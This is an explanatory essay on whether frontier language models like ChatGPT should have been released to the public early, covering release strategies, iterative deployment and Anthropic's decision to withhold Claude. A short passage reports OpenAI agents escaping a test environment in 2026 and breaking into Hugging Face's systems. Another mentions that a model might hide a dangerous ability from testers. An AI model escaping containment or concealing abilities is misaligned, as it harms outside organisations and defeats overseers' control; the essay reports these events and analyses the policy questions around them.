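# Should the public have been given early access to frontier language models so that debate about them could begin?

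## The choice developers faced before ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI put ChatGPT, a chatbot that replies to typed messages in ordinary language, on a free website. Search Engine Journal's *History Of ChatGPT* records 100 million users by early February 2023 and, by OpenAI's own count, more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026. A broad public argument about artificial intelligence followed the launch, and part of it was about the launch itself.

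Frontier language models are the most capable language models in existence at a given time. Early public access means letting anyone use such a model soon after its developer builds it, before anyone understands its effects well. Defenders of OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT say that society could not have begun to debate or prepare for such systems without using them. Some critics reply that the models should have stayed in laboratories for longer. Others say developers should have shown them sooner, but to fewer people and without publicity, so that safety work came before mass use and a commercial race.

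Developers face this choice again with each new model. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations first, whereas it had released ChatGPT directly to the public.

### What a language model is, and who can use one

A language model is a program that predicts text. The autocorrect on a phone relies on one, as Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021) points out. Larger models work on the same principle but use far more context. Google's *LaMDA*, a post presenting the company's conversational model, explains that the model takes in a sentence or a paragraph, works out how the words relate to one another, and predicts which words come next. The program can write a whole page by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again.

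Developers train such a model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions match a large body of text, much of it from the internet. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and LaMDA had 137 billion. Anyone with the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

After this training, the model is a base model, which is awkward to use because it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the internet. Making it converse takes further work, which OpenAI (2022) described when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message.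 OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and it adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The way a developer releases a model determines who can use it. A developer who publishes the weights cannot recall them afterwards. Anyone can download them, but only people with programming skill and suitable hardware will get much use from them.

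A developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. This still takes a programmer, but the developer can turn applicants away or cut them off later. OpenAI (2020) gave this control as one reason for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing it. The company also wanted the income, and it noted that few organisations could afford to run models of that size. It reviewed each customer's program before launch. Structured access is the general name for letting chosen users work with a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself.

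A free chat website removes nearly all of these hurdles. Users need no code, hardware or money, and do not have to explain what they will use the model for. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, its label for a free, unfinished release meant to gather feedback.

The step from API to website was smaller in principle than it looks in hindsight. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), by March 2021 more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3 and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. That November, OpenAI dropped the waiting list, so any developer in a supported country could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021). A year before ChatGPT, the main obstacle for most people was therefore effort rather than permission. ChatGPT's underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. The chat training made the model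 easier to use and, by OpenAI's account, less prone to harmful and untruthful output, but the largest change on 30 November 2022 was in who could reach it.

### What developers released, and when

| Date | Model and developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | Anyone able to run the files; smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, the largest in November |
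| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | Approved applicants, through an API; no waiting list from 18 November 2021 |
| 18 May 2021 | LaMDA, Google | No public access; small groups of registered users in the United States from 25 August 2022 |
| 2022 | Early Claude, Anthropic | No public access |
| August 2022, by most accounts | GPT-4 finishes training, OpenAI | No public access |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Anyone, free, on a website |
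| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | Paying ChatGPT subscribers; developers through a waiting list |
| 14 March 2023 | Claude, Anthropic | Businesses and developers on request |

Google was slowly opening LaMDA to the public before ChatGPT was released, although people often say it kept the model to itself until ChatGPT forced it to act. The public had no access for the first fifteen months, and 9to5Google noted when Google announced LaMDA that the model was not live in any product. But SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reports that the company opened three narrow LaMDA demonstrations to registered members of the public in August 2022. By then Google had spent a year on internal tests and had run rounds of red teaming, in which a developer pays or invites people to make a model misbehave so that it can fix the faults before release. In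 October, Google (2022) also invited people to register on its New Zealand blog.

The entry for early Claude relies mainly on a claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Amodei had said on a podcast that Anthropic had a working version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, but held it back for fear of setting off an arms race. He was speaking more than three years later, and the account makes his company look good. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it, because the post mentions a closed trial with partner companies over "the past few months", which could have begun before or after ChatGPT's launch.

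When OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, both companies restricted access more than OpenAI had with ChatGPT, at least formally. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 after year of training on Azure supercomputer*, reported that GPT-4 went to paying subscribers, with a waiting list for the API. Anthropic asked interested businesses to request access. At the end of that month, VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic quietly expands access to Claude private alpha at open-source event* (2023) that Anthropic's own chat site still had a waiting list, although anyone could already talk to Claude through Poe, Quora's chatbot app.

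### Four options, not two

Developers could choose from at least four policies, which are listed in the table, though people debating the question often argue as if the only options were to release a model or withhold it.

Public access means that nobody selects who can use a model. ChatGPT is the obvious example, and GPT-2's downloadable files are another, for people with the skill to run them. Developers can also grant public access gradually through a staged release, in which they publish smaller versions of a model first and look for harm between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way over nine months.

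"Limited release", or access for selected users, covers such a wide range that advocating it means little without specifying how restricted the access would be. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a strict version used for GPT-2. While OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions of the model, it offered access to four research institutions, each with a topic to study, such as misuse by extremists or the detection of machine-written text. Partners could use the model only for approved research, and they had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for safety review thirty days before sending it to a publisher. GPT-3 was at the loose end of the range in 2021, when tens of thousands of developers had access.

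A developer can also announce a model without letting anyone try it. Google did this in May 2021, when it introduced LaMDA by having it hold one conversation as the planet Pluto and another as a paper aeroplane. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, did the same with its chatbot Sparrow, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. The public has to take the developer's word for what such a model can do. Competitors learn more, because they can work out from a published description what is possible and roughly how to achieve it. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published its small versions, withholding the rest could not stop a determined group from rebuilding the model. Students in Munich and at Brown University had already made their own copies.

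The last option is to withhold the model and say nothing about it. Rivals learn the least this way, but so do legislators, teachers and outside researchers. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4 in the months between the end of its training and March 2023, and according to Amodei, Anthropic did the same with early Claude.

These distinctions matter most for the critics, who agree that OpenAI moved too fast but disagree about whether outsiders should have had more time with the model or less. Some want "earlier, quieter release", which means giving selected users access at an earlier date than the public got it. Others want the model kept in the laboratory, so that outsiders get it later or not at all. GPT-3.5, for example, was ready in early 2022. With a quieter release, OpenAI might have built the chat version that spring and given it to some schools, hospitals and regulators, who would have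 had half a year with it before November. If OpenAI had kept the model in the laboratory, it would not have released a chatbot that November.

Developers who gave access only to selected users also had to choose whether to do so quietly. OpenAI's partnerships over GPT-2 were few but heavily publicised, while Anthropic's closed trial of Claude drew much less notice. A developer that relies on secrecy to avoid provoking competitors has to guard against leaks as well as misuse, which becomes harder as more people get access.

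### The Collingridge dilemma

This kind of argument is older than language models. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that people can usually change a technology's course easily while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reproduces the book's best-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

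*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, says a society needs both knowledge and control to manage a technology's risks. Knowledge means having an idea of what the risks are, which activities drive them and how. Control includes legal authority, administrative capacity and enough political support to act. Collingridge claims that as a technology is used, knowledge grows but control shrinks, because use creates groups with an interest in continuing it.

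Defenders of early public access to ChatGPT emphasize that nobody inside a laboratory can foresee what millions of people will do with a general-purpose writing tool until those people are allowed to try it. Critics worry that once millions depend on the product, and investors and rival companies have committed themselves, it will be too late to steer its development. Releasing a model to selected users first is an attempt to learn something about how people will use it while developers can still change course. Whether this works depends on how much a small group can find out.

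Defenders of early access can also argue that it makes the technology easier to control. If stronger models are coming anyway, it is better to make mistakes with a weak one, because society can then correct them while they do less harm. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing successively stronger models so that the company and society learn from each one. Critics answer that every release also adds to the number of people who want the next one.

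The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and finds that governments and industries brought many hazards under control, including air pollution and the dangers of civil aviation. Millions of polluting cars went onto the road and were cleaned up afterwards, which the article counts as a success only because the environment could tolerate the delay. It also lists kinds of risk that have gone less well, including those that depend heavily on how people respond to an invention and those that come from diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. The risks of language models fit both descriptions well, which is a reason to be careful with the comparison to cars.

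Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, which includes practical advice: prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, keep several options open, and manage entrenchment before it sets in. The forms of access differ a good deal in how easily they can be reversed. Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible, while an API with a few hundred approved customers is easy to close. A free website falls between the two, because OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off at any time, but doing so would have been harder after two months and 100 million users than in the first week.

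Nothing in Collingridge's argument settles which half of the dilemma weighs more for language models. That turns on four questions of fact.

- Did the debate need public access? If papers, demonstrations and access for selected users would have set off much the same debate, the main argument for opening ChatGPT to everyone loses most of its force.
- What did the debate achieve? An early start is worth having if people used the preparation time, the interval between society taking a capability seriously and that capability becoming dangerous, to make laws, build institutions or change how they work.
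- What did mass use teach developers about safety, and at what cost? The comparison is with what red teaming and a limited group of users would have found in the same months.
- Did public release start or speed up a race, in which each developer moves faster, or tests less, because it expects its rivals to do so? If competitors were about to launch anyway, holding ChatGPT back would have bought very little time. If they were waiting for somebody else to go first, it could have bought a great deal.

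## The case for letting the public in early

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, regards the launch of ChatGPT as a public service. He told *The Atlantic*, for its 2023 profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, that the company could have kept building in its own offices for "five more years" and ended up with something "jaw-dropping". The public would then have had no chance to prepare for the shock, which he found "deeply unpleasant to imagine".

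OpenAI had published a fuller version of the argument in February 2023, less than three months after the launch. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. That was its case for iterative deployment. Set out in steps, the argument for early public access runs like this:

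1. People do not take a technology seriously when somebody describes it to them. They have to use it.
2. Institutions such as schools, courts and legislatures need years to adapt.
3. Mistakes cost least while the models are weak.
4. Much stronger models are coming anyway, and releasing weak ones does not bring the strong ones much closer.
5. Developers should therefore let everyone use weak models early.

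The argument depends on its fourth step, though defenders spend the least time on it. If releasing weak models speeds up the arrival of strong ones, the public could end up with less time to prepare. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it did not think society could or should stop AGI's development forever. That supports the first half of the step, that strong models are coming anyway, but doesn't address whether releasing weak ones speeds them up.

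### How well the premises hold

The first premise is the psychological claim that people learn from using AI systems what a research paper cannot teach them. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would let people "personally experience" the systems' benefits and downsides. But use can also mislead. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI complained in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and it called the gap between how most people used AI and what AI could do "immense". People who try a weak model learn what that model can do, and somebody who caught ChatGPT inventing a book title in December 2022 could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to prepare for.

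Altman himself had to rely on description when he told Axios (2026), on the eve of GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon. If the first premise is right, few people will have believed him.

The second premise is easier to accept. In its November 2025 essay, OpenAI compared the work ahead with building codes, fire standards and cybersecurity, which grew up around the internet as a mix of software, encryption, standards and emergency response teams. All of these took time to develop, and no single law or company produced any of them. But the two possible futures OpenAI described in the same essay complicate the argument. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and ordinary public policy can cope with it. In the other, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) develops and spreads at unprecedented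 speed, and OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much about it. An early start is most useful in the first future, where it is least urgently needed. In the second, a few extra years help only if governments use them to build something new.

The third premise is that errors with weak models do little damage and that lessons from weak models will still apply to strong ones. OpenAI made the first claim in 2023, when it said that people can work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Most of the disagreement is about the second claim.

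OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains why the company is optimistic that releasing models helps make later ones safer. OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, each model resembles the next, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. Deployment then "aids rather than opposes safety". If progress comes in a jump, practice on today's model may teach developers little about the model that makes the jump. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" for the field, because people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn, while people who expected a jump saw harm.

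OpenAI hedged this claim, saying that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the hedge should have led OpenAI to a different policy. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. It also objected to the suggestion that the only evidence worth having comes from companies like OpenAI releasing products. The first point is about building superintelligence, so someone can accept it and still defend the release of ChatGPT. The second point does bear on ChatGPT, because it is an open question how much of the safety evidence required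 a public release.

The argument has won a hearing outside OpenAI, including among people who think AI may well end in disaster. Some of them came to find it more reasonable after ChatGPT appeared, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with part of it although he would have kept the models in the laboratory for longer. What appeals to the worriers is the effect on preparation time, which simple arithmetic can express. Suppose that without early release society would take a capability seriously in year *S*, and the capability would become dangerous in year *D*. Preparation time is *D* − *S*. Early release brings the first date forward by *a* years, and it may bring the second forward by *b* years. Preparation time then becomes

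(*D* − *b*) − (*S* − *a*) = (*D* − *S*) + (*a* − *b*)

so early release helps if *a* is larger than *b*. Altman's comparison with five more years in private amounts to saying that *a* is about five and *b* is small.

Critics say that *b* is large because ChatGPT spurred rival companies to catch up. These outside supporters reply that rivals would have reacted the same way whenever anyone released an equivalent model. They add that delay might have made matters worse, since developers would have had more computing power and better techniques in reserve and could have advanced faster once the competition began. They hold this view tentatively, since it depends on how fast the race would have been without ChatGPT.

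Even if all four premises hold, they show only that whoever has to prepare should use the models. The conclusion extends this to "everyone", which follows only if legislators and schools will not act until voters and pupils are already using the models.

### Keeping power out of a few hands

Altman has a second argument for wide access, which would hold even if nobody needed time to prepare. If developers keep their best models to themselves, a few companies decide for everyone what the technology is for and who benefits. OpenAI listed "decentralized power" among the advantages of wide access in 2023, and Altman (2026) made it the first of five principles in *Our principles*. He wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second was much better.

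Altman put the point most bluntly in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it, according to Business Standard's *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. He said the alternative, in which one laboratory in San Francisco holds the technology, prevents anything bad from happening and hands out the benefits, was "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He would refuse it even with a guarantee of no scams and no major hacks, because he expects people to do far more good than harm. Exame's *Altman diz que o mundo deve aceitar 'coisas ruins' da IA* (2026) reports that he excluded truly catastrophic risks, such as humanity losing control of the systems. It also notes that the single laboratory was his own picture of concentrated power, and that Anthropic,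 the rival he was discussing, had not stated this as its aim.

As models improve, the preparation argument weakens, because it depends on the models being weak, while the argument about power gets stronger, because the more a model can do, the more it matters who controls it. Taken alone, the argument about power would support giving the public dangerous models too, but OpenAI does not go that far. In *Introducing AI Futures*, published in 2026, OpenAI wrote that a world where any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people would not have the right balance of power, and neither would one where individuals lacked broad access.

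It is also doubtful that ChatGPT handed over much power. Exame reports that Altman takes access to mean both using the systems and having a say in decisions about their future. ChatGPT gave people only the first, since OpenAI kept control of the model and wrote the rules. In *Governance of superintelligence*, from May 2023, OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a worldwide democratic process for making them. Each new user also made OpenAI more important. A company whose chatbot has more than a billion weekly users may hold more power than one with an unreleased model, even if all of those users are glad to have the chatbot.

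The argument is strongest against a developer that withholds a model and says nothing about it. It is a weaker argument for choosing a free website over other kinds of openness, such as access for regulators and independent researchers, which would also end the secrecy.

### From continuous deployment to limits

OpenAI made the doctrine conditional from the beginning. In February 2023 it wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted. Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and "accelerating an unsafe race". It did not say how anyone would recognise the shift or who would decide that it had happened.

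The 2025 account put more weight on deployment. OpenAI did say that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might confine the model to controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. But Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, complained that the post shifted the burden of proof, favouring release unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). By that November, OpenAI was saying that AI at about the current level should "diffuse everywhere" with little extra regulation, but that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

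In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public had not been using these agents. Iterative deployment helps people get used to a model after its release, but it doesn't protect them from a model that causes harm while the developer is still testing it. Altman seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since Exame reports him saying that safety evaluations must also cover the period when a model is in training.

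OpenAI then held back in ways its 2025 account gave no reason to expect. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also decided not to release a new model that had fallen short of its safety standards. Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν* reports that Altman told CNBC the model had done slightly worse on some safety evaluations, that no large, frightening risk was behind the decision, and that the company was erring on the side of caution. Eighteen months earlier OpenAI had cited its restraint over GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution".

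Altman still held to the doctrine on 18 November 2026, when he told the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that the summer's break-ins were lessons. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), a Chinese report based on the newspaper's coverage, he said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that at the same event he said it would be "very bad" if the world and the developers treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. The two remarks are compatible only if contact with reality can happen more slowly, or with fewer people, than it did after 2022.

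On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's launch, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The main requirement for the first threshold would be that people can still monitor the model.

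Altman admitted in an accompanying post that this was "not a natural position" for him (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The Free Press Journal reports that he marked the anniversary by calling the original ChatGPT a "bumbling preview" and said he had more reservations about the next four years.

In its 2023 plan, OpenAI had already written that developers might at some point need independent review before training a system, and that slowing down together at critical moments would probably be important. By late 2026, it was saying that shared standards were needed now. It had also stopped treating release as the main decision, since it now wanted a limit on how capable a model may become, which would apply even to models that are never released. OpenAI wanted this limit even for perfectly aligned AI, arguing that people may be unable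 to control something far beyond their understanding.

The proposal still lacks detail. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

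OpenAI's position on ordinary models changed much less than its position on the strongest ones. Altman told Politico that he would oppose licensing for systems a generation or two behind the frontier, and he still wanted the public to have them. For the strongest models, Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that OpenAI had begun to support state laws with stricter safety standards than it had previously accepted, as well as a US House bill that would place independent safety evaluators inside leading AI companies.

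### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT

Altman's account in *The Atlantic* implies that OpenAI released ChatGPT to wake up the public, but people who were at the company in November 2022 describe a more modest aim.

Heaven interviewed several of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in *MIT Technology Review*. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the company saw the launch as a research preview. It would give a glimpse of a more polished version of two-year-old technology and, more importantly, help OpenAI fix the technology's flaws by collecting public feedback. Liam Fedus, a scientist, said they had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". John Schulman, another maker, had expected it to gain a following but not mainstream popularity, according to an interview extract that Willison (2025) reproduces.

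Some OpenAI employees also underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, quotes reporting that they started a pool on the number of users in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days. Many employees who had not worked on the launch, including some in safety roles, did not notice that it had happened.

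OpenAI's board did not know about the launch in advance either. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a 2024 podcast interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as Fortune (2024) reports. She testified to much the same in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner is not a neutral witness, because she belonged to the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023, but her account has been consistent and fits what the staff remember. Managers might not bother to inform the board if they thought they were putting a chat window on an old model, but they would have much less excuse if they thought they were about to alert the world to a powerful new intelligence.

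Competition may have played a part. Journalists have reported that OpenAI staff heard rumours that autumn of a chatbot from Anthropic, and Amodei's later claim that Claude was already working makes the rumours believable. It is harder to establish how much the rumours influenced the timing, because the participants quoted above talk about feedback and do not mention rivals.

Critics who accuse OpenAI of inventing its justification afterwards are only partly right. OpenAI's launch announcement already presented ChatGPT as the latest step in its iterative deployment of AI systems, and the practice goes back to the staged release of GPT-2 and the gradual opening of GPT-3. But the common aim of these earlier steps was to look for misuse and learn from it. In February 2023, when ChatGPT was already a sensation, OpenAI first set out in full the idea that release would give "people, policymakers,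 and institutions" time to understand and regulate the technology, and the image of ChatGPT as a warning came even later.

Brundage made a related charge about GPT-2. OpenAI's 2025 post attributed the decision to hold back that model to an old view that AGI would arrive all at once. According to The Decoder, Brundage replied that GPT-2's gradual release had already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. OpenAI seems to have changed the post's wording. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which OpenAI "didn't release the model" and treated its systems with "disproportionate" caution. In the current version, OpenAI "initially" didn't release it, and the caution is "outsized". Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry over GPT-2 was misplaced but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which is closer to Brundage's account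 than to the post's.

This evidence suggests that OpenAI launched ChatGPT mainly to get feedback, perhaps sooner than it otherwise would have because of a rival, and that nobody there expected to start a worldwide debate. Those motives and expectations are little evidence of whether the debate was worth starting. A company can benefit the public without intending to, and other developers could then deliberately adopt the same policy for that benefit.

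The motive matters for two other reasons. If OpenAI adopted the public-debate rationale after the fact because it suited the launch's success, its promise to change course when the risks grow deserves more scrutiny. Also, a developer who wanted society to prepare would have organised the launch differently, for instance by warning schools and briefing legislators in advance, but OpenAI did not warn even its own board.

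### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that OpenAI's February 2023 statement supported a different policy from the one the company followed. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he wrote that a company that wanted society to adjust gradually would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI instead helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and released GPT-4 in March, 104 days after ChatGPT. Alexander argued that nobody thought society had even partly adapted. He wrote that OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it did not do all its research in secret and release everything at once, and that there were many better plans than either that or going at full speed.

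This also weakens Altman's remark about five more years in private. He compares what OpenAI did with the worst alternative. The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a closer comparison, because it was something like Alexander's policy. By 2025 OpenAI was describing that release as excessively cautious.

Alexander's rule is too strict as he states it. Society has still not fully adapted to the internet, so a developer who waited for full adaptation might never release a second model. Alexander also leaves out that OpenAI held back the finished GPT-4 for about seven months. That delay gave OpenAI time to test the model, but the public did not know it existed and so could not prepare for it.

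OpenAI could instead have skipped the chat version of GPT-3.5 and released GPT-4 first, in March 2023. Rivals would have been alerted a few months later than they were, and a more impressive model might have made up for the public's later start. But GPT-4 would have reached far fewer people unless OpenAI had also dropped its early restrictions on the model.

Alexander's deeper complaint is that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they use up the years left before AI becomes dangerous. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. That would leave researchers working on how to control such systems eight years instead of twenty, making *b* twelve years in the notation above. This figure is much too high for ChatGPT's effect, because a forecast can also move when people discover that they had underestimated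 existing progress, and Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. He is more convincing about who loses. Safety researchers already took the danger seriously, so for them *a* is zero and any acceleration is a pure loss. Legislators and the public took it less seriously, so they might gain from the same release.

He had not asked OpenAI how it would answer, so he constructed three replies himself.

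- **The race argument.** The careful developers have a lead of, say, two years, and can spend it only once. If they slow down now, researchers get two more years to stop chatbots saying offensive things. If they wait until dangerous systems are close, researchers get two more years with the systems that matter.
- **The compute argument.** Building giant computers is slow and hard to hide. If developers find the efficient methods now, further progress will depend on such computers and will be gradual. If they leave those methods undiscovered, a later AI could find them and improve itself very quickly.
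- **The fire alarm argument.** Sooner or later an AI will do something frightening enough to unite governments and developers. It would be better for that to happen five years before the real danger than five months before it, and moving faster now might lengthen the interval.

The race argument is the best of these for OpenAI, because it explains why a company might believe in gradual change and still refuse to pause in 2023. It also fits OpenAI's statement, which put the slowdown at future "critical junctures". Alexander doubted that anyone could keep a lead long enough to use it. DeepMind had thought it was establishing one, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but within months of GPT's appearance at least three other companies had comparable language models. Researchers also told Alexander that existing systems already gave them as much work as they could handle. And the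 plan required companies to start behaving in an exemplary way just when their products were becoming most valuable.

OpenAI has since done better than he feared on that last point. It stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, while in the race argument the careful developer slows down before such an incident. OpenAI also had no comfortable lead to give up. Altman said at DealBook that he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe and that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing. He called for shared standards so that the more cautious company would not fall behind.

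## The case for keeping the models in the laboratory longer

Scott Alexander wanted OpenAI to leave more time between releases. A stricter position is that no developer should have released a capable chatbot to the public in 2022. Most people who hold it object to selling the models before anyone knows how to make them reliably safe, not to building them.

People who favored waiting argue that in 2022 developers were making models more capable much faster than they were learning to understand or control them. A popular product widens that gap, because it attracts investors and customers who pay for capability and shows rivals that a market exists. Once those rivals have products of their own, any developer that stops to do safety work loses customers, staff and funding. Supporters of waiting therefore conclude that the company that could launch first should hold back, because it can still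 wait without falling behind and so is in the best position to prevent this.

The claim about safety research is the best supported. Developers train neural networks instead of writing out their rules, so in 2022 even the people who had built a chatbot could not look inside it to see why it gave a particular answer. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in *TIME*, explains that researchers tested whether a model was safe by talking to it and examining its replies. A model that could hide a dangerous ability might pass such a test. In May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic announced that its researchers had identified millions of patterns inside a version of Claude, each standing for a concept, and that they could alter its behaviour by switching those patterns on and off.

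Safety research also needs capable models. In a conversation Anthropic recorded among its founders, one recalled that they had made language models bigger at OpenAI because the existing ones weren't smart enough for training on human feedback. The case for keeping models in the laboratory is therefore a case for building them without releasing them. It rests on the assumption that building models in private provokes rivals much less than selling them does.

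Companies can still delay releasing a model once a race has begun, although competition makes waiting harder and they will do less of it. Amodei has admitted that his own company feels the strain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that he left OpenAI partly because he thought it gave too little attention to safety, and that he now struggles to reconcile Anthropic's founding mission with commercial pressure. Yet the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026, amid fierce competition, Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public.

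Amodei compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. If two developers both hold back, both have time for safety work. If only one launches, it takes the market. If both launch, they split the market and neither has time for safety work. Each earns more by launching, whatever the other does, so both launch and end up worse off than if they had held back.

Comparing the release of models to a prisoner's dilemma weakens the argument that the first mover should wait. In a true prisoner's dilemma the rival launches either way, so a developer that holds back gives up the market and prevents nothing. Holding back helps only if the rival would also prefer to wait when confident that others are waiting. Game theorists call that situation a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on what each player believes about the others. A developer that hopes to prevent a race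 by holding back therefore has to let its rivals know it is doing so.

### Anthropic's decision in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about fifty employees and had just finished training Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. By Perrigo's account, Amodei knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and chose to keep testing it internally. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

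Amodei explained his reasons more fully on the February 2026 podcast (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He said Anthropic had worried that an arms race would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were before anyone had released one. After someone else released a model, Anthropic decided that the race had begun and that it could release its own.

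That is a narrower policy than keeping a model in the laboratory until it is safe. A rival's launch prompted Anthropic to release Claude, and Amodei did not say that Claude had passed any test in the meantime.

An earlier source supports what he recalled three years later. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The essay puts the training a few months earlier than Perrigo does, perhaps because the company trained several versions. It is good evidence that the delay happened, but outsiders have only the company's word for the motive.

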